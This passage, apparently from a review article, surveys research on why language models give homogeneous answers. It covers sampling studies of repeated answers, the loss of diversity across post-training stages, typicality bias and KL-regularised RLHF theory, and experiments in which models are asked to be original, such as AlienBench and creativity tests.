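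For the human comparison, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly that lives in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five published answers from GPT-4o were Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Although all eight researchers worked or studied at one institution, they gave more varied answers than most of the models.

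This comparison is between one model asked repeatedly and eight people who each answered once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that any one person would probably recommend the same car every time, while a population would recommend many. Whether a model should behave like one person or like a population depends on the request. When millions of users each ask once, a model that answers consistently gives them all the same suggestion.

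### Repeated plots

A story can use new words and characters but repeat an old plot. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue a Franz Kafka short story 100 times from the point where a lost man asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells the man to give up, and turns away. None of the continuations resembled that ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. Sixteen mentioned a bakery. It is sensible to have the policeman give directions, but nothing in the story favours the second left over other routes.

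To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues divided stories into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each point. GPT-4 then judged whether a segment's events also appeared in continuations that branched off earlier. The researchers calculated −log *p*, where *p* is the share of continuations that contained the events. An event that appears in half of the continuations contributes about 0.7, and one that appears in one out of twenty contributes 3. A segment's final score is an average of these values that gives more weight to the earliest branches, because an event is more predictable if a model produces it with little of the story to go on.

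In one human-written story, neighbours find notes under their doors that read "Duck!", and the last neighbour to emerge holds up a note that reads "Goose." That ending scored 13.82, while an earlier passage in which the neighbours wonder what is going on scored 3.00. The scores correlated moderately (0.55) with how surprising four readers found segments of nine machine-written stories.

The researchers compared human stories with stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3, using 50 prompts from an online writing forum and 50 summaries of television episodes. Human stories scored significantly higher. The two models' plots also overlapped. When the researchers scored Llama 3's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of Llama 3's own, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the forum stories, while human stories scored more than six points higher than Llama 3's.

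Xu and colleagues, however, compared the human stories with a model's continuations, not with other people's stories from the same prompt. A high score therefore shows that a person wrote something the model rarely would, but not that people's plots differ from one another. A hundred people could all score high with the same ending if the model never used it.

### One-word answers from newer models

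Recent models show concentration similar to that of the older GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Parikh sent 96 prompts, eight times each, to 105 models, including 2026 releases such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." called for one-word answers, so Parikh could count exact matches without embeddings or a judge.

"Oak" made up 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Other categories were much more varied. For example, honesty was the most common virtue, with only 23% of the answers. The prompt "Pick a word" allowed almost any English word, yet 46% of the answers were "serendipity". "Oak" was just as dominant when Parikh removed the one-word limit, so the limit does not explain the pattern.

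The answer models give most often is not always the most common word in ordinary text. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetables models named and "potato" less than 1%. Only 14 categories had a leading answer that was also, of all the answers given, the most common word in ordinary text. When models gave a different answer from the leading one, they still tended to give the same alternative. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

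For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with surveys from around 2004 in which American undergraduates listed examples of each category. The most common answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among the students' first responses, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 categories. Only 31% of the students listed "oak" first. Countries were an exception, since 66% of students named the United States and models almost never did. The tasks differed in that the students listed several examples while the models chose one.

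Parikh also counted one vote per model, treating each model as one person, which avoids one weakness of NoveltyBench. With this count, the most common answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students' in the 14 categories with complete human data. Different models therefore agree with one another more than different people do, at least on simple categories.

Newer models do not always give more conventional answers than older ones. Parikh scored each model by its average surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability of its answers among all the other models' answers. One extra bit means an answer is half as likely. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, but some recent Claude models became less so. There was no clear trend across all models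 once Parikh separated small models from large ones. Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. Among 25 models whose reasoning users can switch off, average surprisal was 1.54 with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

### Variation in rated originality

A model's answers can be concentrated and still vary in originality. Haase and Hanel (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave 14 models two standard creativity tests, one of which asks for alternative uses of everyday objects. All the models beat the average person on that test. But the same model's answers to the same prompt ranged from below average to original, and only 0.28% of all responses matched the top 10% of human responses.

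These results are compatible with the others, because originality ratings and similarity measure different things. If a model compares time to a river in eight answers out of ten, the other two can still earn much higher ratings. Two answers can also share an idea but differ in how well they develop it. Because the ratings range widely, a single answer is a poor guide to a model's originality. A researcher who happened to get one of the better answers would overestimate the model, and a user who gets a poor one may do better by asking again.

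### Before and after post-training

Researchers test whether post-training makes outputs more alike by comparing a base model with assistants built from it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, did this with Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely, until they had 1,500 valid answers. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to choose, while the base model favoured it only slightly. The post-trained versions deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much as the base model, or more.

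With this prompt, unlike "Name a tree", the user requests a particular spread of answers, so a model that keeps choosing 7 has not complied. When the models produced ten numbers in one reply, they covered the range more evenly. But the post-trained versions' lists most often contained no repeats, while truly random lists of this kind most often contain three.

West and Potts also tested short poems. People compared poems from the base model and two assistants for originality, pleasantness and overall preference, in separate contests on four topics. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics, but never won for pleasantness and won only once for preference. Preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34). Training on such preferences could therefore make poems more pleasant without making them more original.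 The test used only five poems per model on each topic, and a winning poem shows a model's best work rather than its average.

Later work followed models through the stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage, trains a model on sample requests and answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for results such as correct solutions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Each version produced 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 kinds of task.

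The average embedding distance between outputs fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two finished assistants. One assistant, trained on worked reasoning from only two other models, lost 62% of the original diversity during supervised fine-tuning. The other, trained on more varied sources, lost 38% during fine-tuning and a further 23% during preference training. The choice of training examples may therefore affect when a model loses diversity, though both assistants kept little more than a third of it.

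Some of the lost diversity was worthless because it came from the base model's many different mistakes. Training that removes those mistakes makes the outputs more alike. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss came from correct solutions becoming more similar, compared with 83% for correct responses on a test of following precise instructions. Karouzos and colleagues could not separate the two effects in stories, which have no correct answer. A judge model rated the assistants' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, so part of the base model's variety may have been bad writing.

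Measures of diversity can disagree because they capture different properties of the text. On the story task, one assistant's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning that its stories became more similar even as their language became more varied. Padmakumar and colleagues applied a measure to both base and post-trained OLMo models that is based on how many word sequences are absent from the training data. It does not account for similarity between outputs, so fifty metaphors about a river could all score well and still express one idea.

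### Whether base models already favour the same answers

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training mainly reveals preferences that a base model already has. They sent the 100 queries from the Artificial Hivemind study to four models at each stage of post-training. Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar.

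They then tested base models, which have not gone through post-training, on metaphors. When they gave the base version of Llama 3.1 an unfinished sentence that began "Here is a metaphor about time", it continued with varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors. A few words in the style of an assistant were enough to make the base models' metaphors repetitive, which complicates any claim that post-training alone causes mode collapse.

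Fortier and colleagues also tried to change which metaphors a base model uses most often. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its answers and did not adopt the sandwich comparison. It did adopt the comparison when they repeated the example five to seven times. A single example was enough to make a comparison much more common if the model already favoured it. The experiments covered only five topics and one small model, and commercial fine-tuning uses far more data.

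Parikh's results partly support this account. For each category, Parikh took the models' six or so most popular answers and checked how three base models ranked them. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But fine-tuning also seems able to add a favourite. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave "serendipity" in 199 answers when asked to pick a word. After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, although the word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples. Later stages of training do not always strengthen a favourite that fine-tuning adds. By the end of post-training, the share for "serendipity" had fallen to 2%.

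## Theory of why training favours the typical answer

The sampling studies show that models concentrate on a few answers and that post-training usually makes them more concentrated. They don't explain why training has this effect, or why a user who asks for something different may still get the usual answer. Most theoretical work is about training, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the effect of the request.

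### A request as evidence

Suppose a model has only two answers to "Write a metaphor about time". Its prior gives a river 0.90 and a thief 0.10. The user then adds "be original". One way to picture the effect is to treat the instruction as evidence about which answer the user wants. If the instruction fits the thief five times as well as the river, Bayes' rule divides the odds on the river by five:

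new odds on the river = (0.90 ÷ 0.10) ÷ 5 = 1.8

Odds of 1.8 to 1 are a probability of 64%. The river's share has fallen by 26 points, so the model has partly complied, but a user who asks once will probably still get a river. To bring the river below half, the instruction must favour the thief by more than nine to one.

The arithmetic illustrates how much the starting point matters, because the same five-to-one instruction has very different effects on different priors. It doesn't necessarily describe how a language model works, since a model computes each token from the whole prompt and need not hold a prior and multiply it by anything.

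| Usual answer before the request | After a five-to-one instruction | Ratio needed to bring it below half |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 64% | 9 |
| 95% | 79% | 19 |
| 99% | 95% | 99 |

In Parikh's survey of models, 95% of the trees named were "oak", so it would take a strong instruction to make a different tree the likely answer. Compliance can therefore be low because the model responds weakly to the request or because its prior is very strong, and a compliance score alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers who study forbidden words call a word's starting probability its semantic pressure.

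Some priors are far more extreme than those in the table. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should come up equally often, but more than 94% of the replies gave the same option. On some prompts, one option was more than a million times as likely as another (a gap of over 14 on a natural-log scale). At those odds, an instruction that favoured the other option by a thousand to one would make no visible difference.

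The illustration can't show how strongly a given instruction will affect a model's output. GPT-6 Luna's large response in AlienBench suggests that a request can outweigh a strong prior when it names what to depart from.

### Whether "original" has its own typical answer

With only two answers, any probability the river loses goes to the thief. With more answers, the request also affects how the alternatives share that probability. Suppose the river has a probability of 90%, and a moth eating a coat and an unpaid bill have 5% each. If the word "original" multiplies the weight of the moth by 50 and the weight of the bill by only 2, the river falls to 26%, the moth rises to 71% and the bill falls to 3%. The river is no longer the most likely answer, but the moth is now nearly as dominant as the river was.

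One plausible explanation is that a model asked for originality gives a typical example of "original" writing. A model learns the word "original" from the texts in which it occurs, such as reviews, writing competitions and story collections. It may therefore associate the word with the kind of text that people call original, which has its own clichés. For example, a hive mind made of crystal may be common in stories that people describe as original, even though it is rare in descriptions of animals.

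The evidence for it is so far indirect. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) reports that models' samples shift from the statistical average of a concept towards an implicit ideal of it. If a model has such an ideal for "an original story", its samples might shift towards that too. Parikh's models often answered "serendipity" when asked for any word, although it is uncommon in ordinary text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that each model has its own stock names, such as Elara for Google's Gemma models, which appear far more often in its stories than in human ones. A model's cliché can therefore be rare in human writing. However, none of these prompts asked for originality.

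Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by sampling a model many times with and without the word "original" in the prompt. If the hypothesis is right, adding the word should increase the frequency of a few alternatives to the usual answer much more than the rest. If the word merely makes the usual answer less likely, the alternatives should stay in the same proportions to one another. For models with published training data, researchers could also check whether those few answers are unusually common in documents that people describe as original.

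A more convincing experiment would be to fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same stories, labelling the sea stories "original" for one copy and the desert stories "original" for the other. If the label's associations matter, a request for an original story should produce more sea stories from the first copy and more desert stories from the second.

### How a small bias in ratings sharpens probabilities

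In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to typicality bias in the people who rate models' answers, a preference for familiar text over less familiar text of equal quality. They base this on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better.

The argument depends on how preference training works. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*), and a larger difference between two scores means a greater chance that people choose the higher one. Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage:

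objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(*y*) ÷ π_ref(*y*)) over the new model's answers, where π(*y*) is the probability the new model gives an answer and π_ref(*y*) is the probability the reference model gives it. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. β sets the weight of the penalty, which makes the new model less likely to exploit errors in the reward model.

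At the best possible solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. That requires *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*) ÷ π_ref(*y*)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the reward has two parts, the answer's true quality and a bonus for being typical. They measure typicality by the log probability that a base model gives the answer, and use that base model as the reference:

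*r*(*y*) = true quality + α log π_ref(*y*)

The number α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the solution gives

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is greater than 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the power is 3.

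| Metaphor for time | Reference probability | Cubed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| Thief | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Sandwich | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Training has raised the river metaphor's share from half of the answers to more than three-quarters, even though all three metaphors are assumed to be equally good. A temperature of one-third also raises probabilities to the power 3, but it acts on each token, while the formula acts on whole answers. Turning the temperature up would therefore not exactly reverse the training.

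The change also makes a request for originality less effective. Under the reference probabilities, an instruction that favoured the thief and the sandwich even slightly would have reduced the river's probability to below half. After training, the instruction must favour them by more than 3.6 to one to do the same.

The formula also holds for every prompt, including those that contain the word "original". Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most likely answer to each prompt, and that this answer differs between prompts. If "an original metaphor about time" has its own typical answer, preference training should make that answer more likely too.

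### Measuring the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

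An answer one standard deviation above average in relative typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than one that was one standard deviation below. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was still 0.46 to 0.49.

They also checked four other sets of preferences with five base models, sampling 2,500 pairs from each set. The preferred answer was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The lowest figures are within sampling error of chance, and these comparisons did not hold correctness constant. In one of the four sets the ratings came from GPT-4, so the pattern may not be limited to human raters. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that model judges seem to prefer their own writing because they prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

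These results show that raters tend to choose more probable text, but the reason is less certain. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer, better organised or more fluent, and a base model may give that one a higher probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Some of α could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for better writing. Raters were also judging helpfulness in general, so their ratings don't show how people would choose between two stories after asking for an original one.

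The formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to only about 0.003 on the total. If β is 0.1, the power is then about 1.03, compared with 6.7 if the α of 0.57 applied to the total. The measured α therefore does not show that training cubes the probabilities of whole stories, although even a power of 1.03 can have some effect because long answers can differ enormously in probability.

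### Accounts that blame the optimisation method

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that RLHF would favour some answers too strongly even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly. They first consider training without a penalty. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the first earns a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises reward will always give it.

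Adding the KL penalty prevents this but creates a different problem. When β is 1, the new odds between two answers are the reference odds multiplied by the odds in people's preferences. Suppose people prefer the thief to the river by 70 to 30, but the reference model gives the river 90%. The result is

(0.90 × 0.30) ÷ (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70) = 0.79

The trained model would still choose the river 79% of the time, although most people like it less. If the reference model chose the river 99% of the time, the trained model would choose it 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the error comes from the reference model. Replacing KL with other common distance measures would not help either.

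Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided real reference models are by generating two random answers to each prompt with Llama 2 7B. The reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They acknowledge that length may explain much of this. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, however familiar its content. When they replaced the KL penalty with one designed to match people's preferences, the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The KL penalty therefore seems to contribute to the problem, but most of the mismatch remained.

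*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same solution but emphasises small values of β. In that solution, the ratio between two answers' probabilities is its starting value multiplied by exp(difference in reward ÷ β), so a small difference in reward can become a huge difference in probability. With β at 0.001, the paper's example of a weak penalty, if one story scores 0.01 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 22,000-fold. This happens even when the optimisation works correctly, because the best solution to the objective has a single dominant answer.

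Many developers also train models on tasks with verifiable answers, where every correct solution earns the same reward. Correct solutions then keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β, so a rare but correct method stays rare compared with a common one. For a rare answer to become as likely as a common one, its reward would have to be higher by β times the log of the ratio between their reference probabilities. Typicality bias instead gives the rare answer a lower reward.

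A common explanation of mode collapse is the direction in which training measures KL divergence. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for missing any part of its target, which encourages the model to cover all of it. Reinforcement learning penalises the model only where it places probability, so it can settle on one good region and ignore others. However, GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the penalty does not necessarily restore variety.

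*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar result for strategies in reasoning tasks. By its formula, a strategy that starts with half of the probability will reach at least 95% under the reversed penalty if its reward exceeds every other strategy's by ten times β. Under the usual penalty, about three times β is enough, so reversing the penalty makes collapse harder but does not rule it out.

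Other theoretical work treats the KL penalty as a way to protect diversity. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that adding it preserves some diversity but reduces accuracy on the training tasks. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that no answer's probability falls to zero under the penalty, provided that the reference model gave every answer a nonzero probability. But the proof still allows an answer's probability to fall to one in 22,000, which no user would be able to tell from zero.

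The size of β reconciles these claims. A strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference, including the answers that were already most likely, while a weak one lets small differences in reward dominate. Neither penalty makes equally good answers equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure this creates.

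### Evidence that bears on the dispute

The accounts differ most clearly on answers that are equally good. The ideal solution keeps the river, the thief and the sandwich at 50%, 30% and 20% if raters are unbiased, but these shares become 78%, 17% and 5% if raters have the typicality bias in the example.

Narrowing among equally good answers would not prove that people prefer typical text, though, because real training doesn't reach the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong, and a model that can't represent the ideal mixture of right answers exactly. When β is small, being right slightly more often counts for more than staying close to the reference, so training tends towards a model that gives only a few of the right answers, even if nobody prefers typical text.

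A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model by the same method, one on ordinary preferences and the other on preferences in which the chosen answers are no more typical than the rejected ones. If typicality bias is the main cause of the loss of variety, the second copy should lose much less.

The existing evidence is mostly about when diversity disappears during training. Typicality bias acts through comparisons between answers, which models are usually trained on only after supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the Tulu 3 models, which start from Llama 3.1 70B. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tracked the diversity of OLMo 2 7B's answers to two sets of prompts across its training stages. Their score measures how improbable an answer is under a separate base model, given nine other answers to the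 same prompt, and is reduced for incoherent text.

| Models and prompts | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| OLMo 2, general requests | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 |
| OLMo 2, NoveltyBench prompts | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 |

Khoriaty and colleagues predicted that preference training would reduce diversity because of typicality bias, and diversity did fall at that stage. But in all three rows, between two-thirds and four-fifths of the loss came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Neither typicality bias in the preference data nor the KL penalty can directly explain that earlier loss, because both enter training only at later stages.

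Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* summarises work in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's outputs can be less varied or more varied than the data they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to that data in both cases.

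The training examples may explain the disagreement, as they seemed to for the two Olmo 3 assistants that Karouzos and colleagues studied. Much of their training data came from other finished assistants, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. If typicality bias had already narrowed the writing of those older assistants, a new model could become just as narrow by imitating them, before anyone compared its own answers. The timing of the loss is therefore weaker evidence against typicality bias than it first appears.

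Karouzos and colleagues also tested six models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no KL penalty. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. They should have lost much more if maximising reward always caused a general collapse. Models rewarded for working code kept 88%, and those rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. None of the six was rewarded for creative writing, and the judge rated their stories no better than the base model's, so the result does not show what a reward for good stories would do. In an assistant rewarded for correct answers, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on a set of school mathematics problems.

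Typicality bias also can't explain every favourite by itself. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which never changes the order of equally good answers, so the most likely answer after training should also have been the most likely before it. But Parikh found that "serendipity" became a favourite of OLMo 3.1 only after supervised fine-tuning.

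## Experiments that ask models to be original

Theory can explain why a model might still give its usual answer when asked for originality, but measuring how often this happens requires an experiment in which models do the same task with and without the request. AlienBench has this design, and the request had a very large effect.

### Asking for something unlike Earth life

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote six prompts. One simply asked for an alien creature, another asked for one as different as possible from Earth life, and a third asked for a full description of the creature's biology. The other three specified planets with no light, ten times Earth's gravity, and oceans of liquid ammonia, respectively. Ten models answered each prompt 30 times at a temperature of 1. Three judge models then filled in the ten-feature checklist for each creature, and the researchers averaged the judges'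 scores.

| Model | Plain request | "As different as possible" | Change | High gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.18 | 9.87 | +6.69 | 2.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 8.82 | +6.66 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 9.61 | +6.54 | 2.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 9.19 | +5.99 | 4.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 9.82 | +5.56 | 2.69 |
| Qwen3.8 | 4.54 | 9.81 | +5.27 | 1.29 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 | 9.31 | +4.75 | 1.24 |
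| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.99 | 8.68 | +4.69 | 1.97 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.16 | 9.42 | +4.26 | 2.38 |
| Ministral 3 | 6.88 | 8.74 | +1.86 | 3.40 |
| Average | 4.10 | 9.33 | +5.23 | 2.20 |

Every model complied. Even the lowest score with the request (8.68) was well above the highest score without it (6.88).

The wording of the request probably helped the models, because it specified Earth animals as the thing to depart from and the checklist measured departure from them. A model could go through the features of Earth animals and replace them one by one, describing a creature with no head, limbs or brain. A request to "be original" provides no such list. The scores therefore show that models respond strongly to a request with a clear reference, but they might respond less to a vague one.

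An unusual setting helped much less than the explicit request. Ammonia oceans raised the average score from 4.10 to 5.20, and darkness made no detectable difference. High gravity lowered the scores of nine models out of ten. A likely reason is that the standard answer to strong gravity is a low, heavy animal on several thick legs, which still has a head, limbs and matching left and right sides.

The noun in the prompt may have mattered more than the setting. To check how much wording affected the scores, the researchers tried five other versions of the plain request, with ten answers per model for each. The three versions that still asked for a "creature" had average scores between 4.28 and 4.55 across the ten models. The version that asked for a "living being" averaged 5.50, and the one that asked for an "organism" averaged 6.48. Neither mentioned originality, yet "organism" raised the average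 almost half as much as the explicit request did. These two versions changed other words too, so the noun may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern suggests that the word "creature" leads models towards something with a head and legs.

### What the alien scores leave open

The researchers also gave the plain request to 100 people, whose creatures averaged 1.93. All ten models scored higher, although GPT-6 Luna's 2.16 was within the 95% confidence interval for the human average (1.57 to 2.31). None of the people were asked for a creature as different as possible, so the study can't show whether they would have complied as strongly as the models did.

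Even the comparison on the plain request is uneven. The checklist treats anything a description omits as Earth-like, and people had to write at least 100 words, while Ministral 3 averaged 1,916 tokens. The instructions told people to describe the creature's body, movement and senses. Of their creatures, 48% departed from the Earth norm on senses, but only 6% did on reproduction and 5% on how the creature thinks. Many people probably never mentioned those last two. The instructions also barred people, but not the models, from using a creature from a book, film or game.

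Length affects the comparison between models too. Grok 4.7 had 0.60 departures per 100 tokens and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 0.09, so DeepSeek's scores depend more on how much it writes. But length can't explain most of the effect of the explicit request, because the prompt that asked for a full description raised the average only to 5.08, far below the 9.33 the explicit request produced.

A more basic problem is that the models' training data probably includes decades of science fiction and descriptions of Ward's task. One of Ministral 3's creatures, which scored 6.00, drifts among floating crystal caverns, has a glowing, gelatinous body, and thinks with a core of plasma. These features depart from Earth life, but a reader of science fiction may have seen them before.

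AlienBench also scores each creature separately, so a model that described the same crystal cloud 30 times could score 10 every time. Scores varied less under the explicit request (standard deviations of 0.29 to 0.70) than under the plain one (0.98 to 2.28). But scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary, so this doesn't show that the creatures were alike. All the descriptions are public, so others could compare them directly.

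### Whether different models give different answers

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people and compared the answers with one another. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

In the alternative uses test, participants listed up to ten uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In the forward flow test, they started with a word such as "candle" and kept writing down the next word that came to mind. In the divergent association test, they listed ten words as different from one another as possible.

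For the alternative uses test, Wenger and Kenett measured originality as the embedding distance between the object's name and the words in each proposed use. For the other tests, they used the distance between the words in a list. They measured variability as the embedding distance between two participants' complete answers, so lower numbers mean more similar answers. Because models from the same developer might resemble each other, the main comparison of variability used seven models from seven developers.

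| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On average, the models' answers were about as original as people's but much more similar to one another. Switching to a different developer's model seems to add little variety. In another test with ten objects, five models from the Llama family had a variability of 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 for models from different developers.

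Some of the gap in variability between models and people comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, variability rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. This cut the gap by about half, but the difference was still large and statistically significant.

The next experiment tested whether asking for creativity would help, using the alternative uses test and the same seven models. The request was in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The ordinary system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The "more creative" version asked for imaginative, outside-the-box thinking. The "very creative" version added that the model was about to take a creativity test, that its answers should be as novel, original and bold as possible, and that the highest score would earn it $200. The "not creative" version asked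 for answers that were as generic as possible.

| Participants and system prompt | Originality | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.695 | 0.738 |
| Models, ordinary | 0.711 | 0.459 |
| Models, more creative | 0.733 | 0.503 |
| Models, very creative | 0.754 | 0.576 |
| Models, not creative | 0.702 | 0.492 |

The "very creative" prompt raised originality by 0.043 and variability by 0.117. The rise in variability closed about 42% of the gap between models and people, so the models did not all just move from one shared answer to another. But their answers remained far more alike than people's.

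In the last row, asking for generic answers also made the models differ more, by nearly as much as the "more creative" prompt did. Some of the added variety may therefore come from using any unusual system prompt, whatever its content, possibly because models interpret strange instructions in different ways.

Wenger and Kenett also asked people for "creative uses" but asked models only for "uses", so the ordinary prompt puts the models at a disadvantage. The "very creative" row is a fairer comparison because both groups were asked for creativity, and a gap of 0.162 remains. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might respond differently to the same system prompts. The study did not measure how much one model's answers vary when it repeats a test.

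### Short requests and elaborate methods

A request for originality can also include a method for finding original ideas. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods designed to help people escape fixation also help models. They wrote 81 briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures, such as an irrigation system or messages for a political campaign. They made six versions of each brief by adding adjectives that ranged from typical to surprising. They then gave the briefs to five models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, using 25 different prompts.

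Two control prompts only asked for solutions. Nineteen others turned established creativity methods into step-by-step instructions. The methods included brainstorming, design thinking (which starts from users' needs), SCAMPER (a checklist of ways to alter existing things) and TRIZ (a problem-solving method from Soviet engineering). The researchers wrote the remaining four prompts specifically for AI. One told models to go beyond obvious answers and include "wild, futuristic, or playful directions", and another asked for ideas outside conventional categories.

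The researchers measured an idea's novelty as its embedding distance from the nearest idea that the control prompts produced for the brief without adjectives. For each method, the table shows the version with the highest average novelty.

| Prompt | Ideas per list | Average novelty | Novelty of the top five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19.2 | 0.474 | 0.571 |
| Design thinking | 14.1 | 0.477 | 0.557 |
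| SCAMPER | 11.7 | 0.494 | 0.554 |
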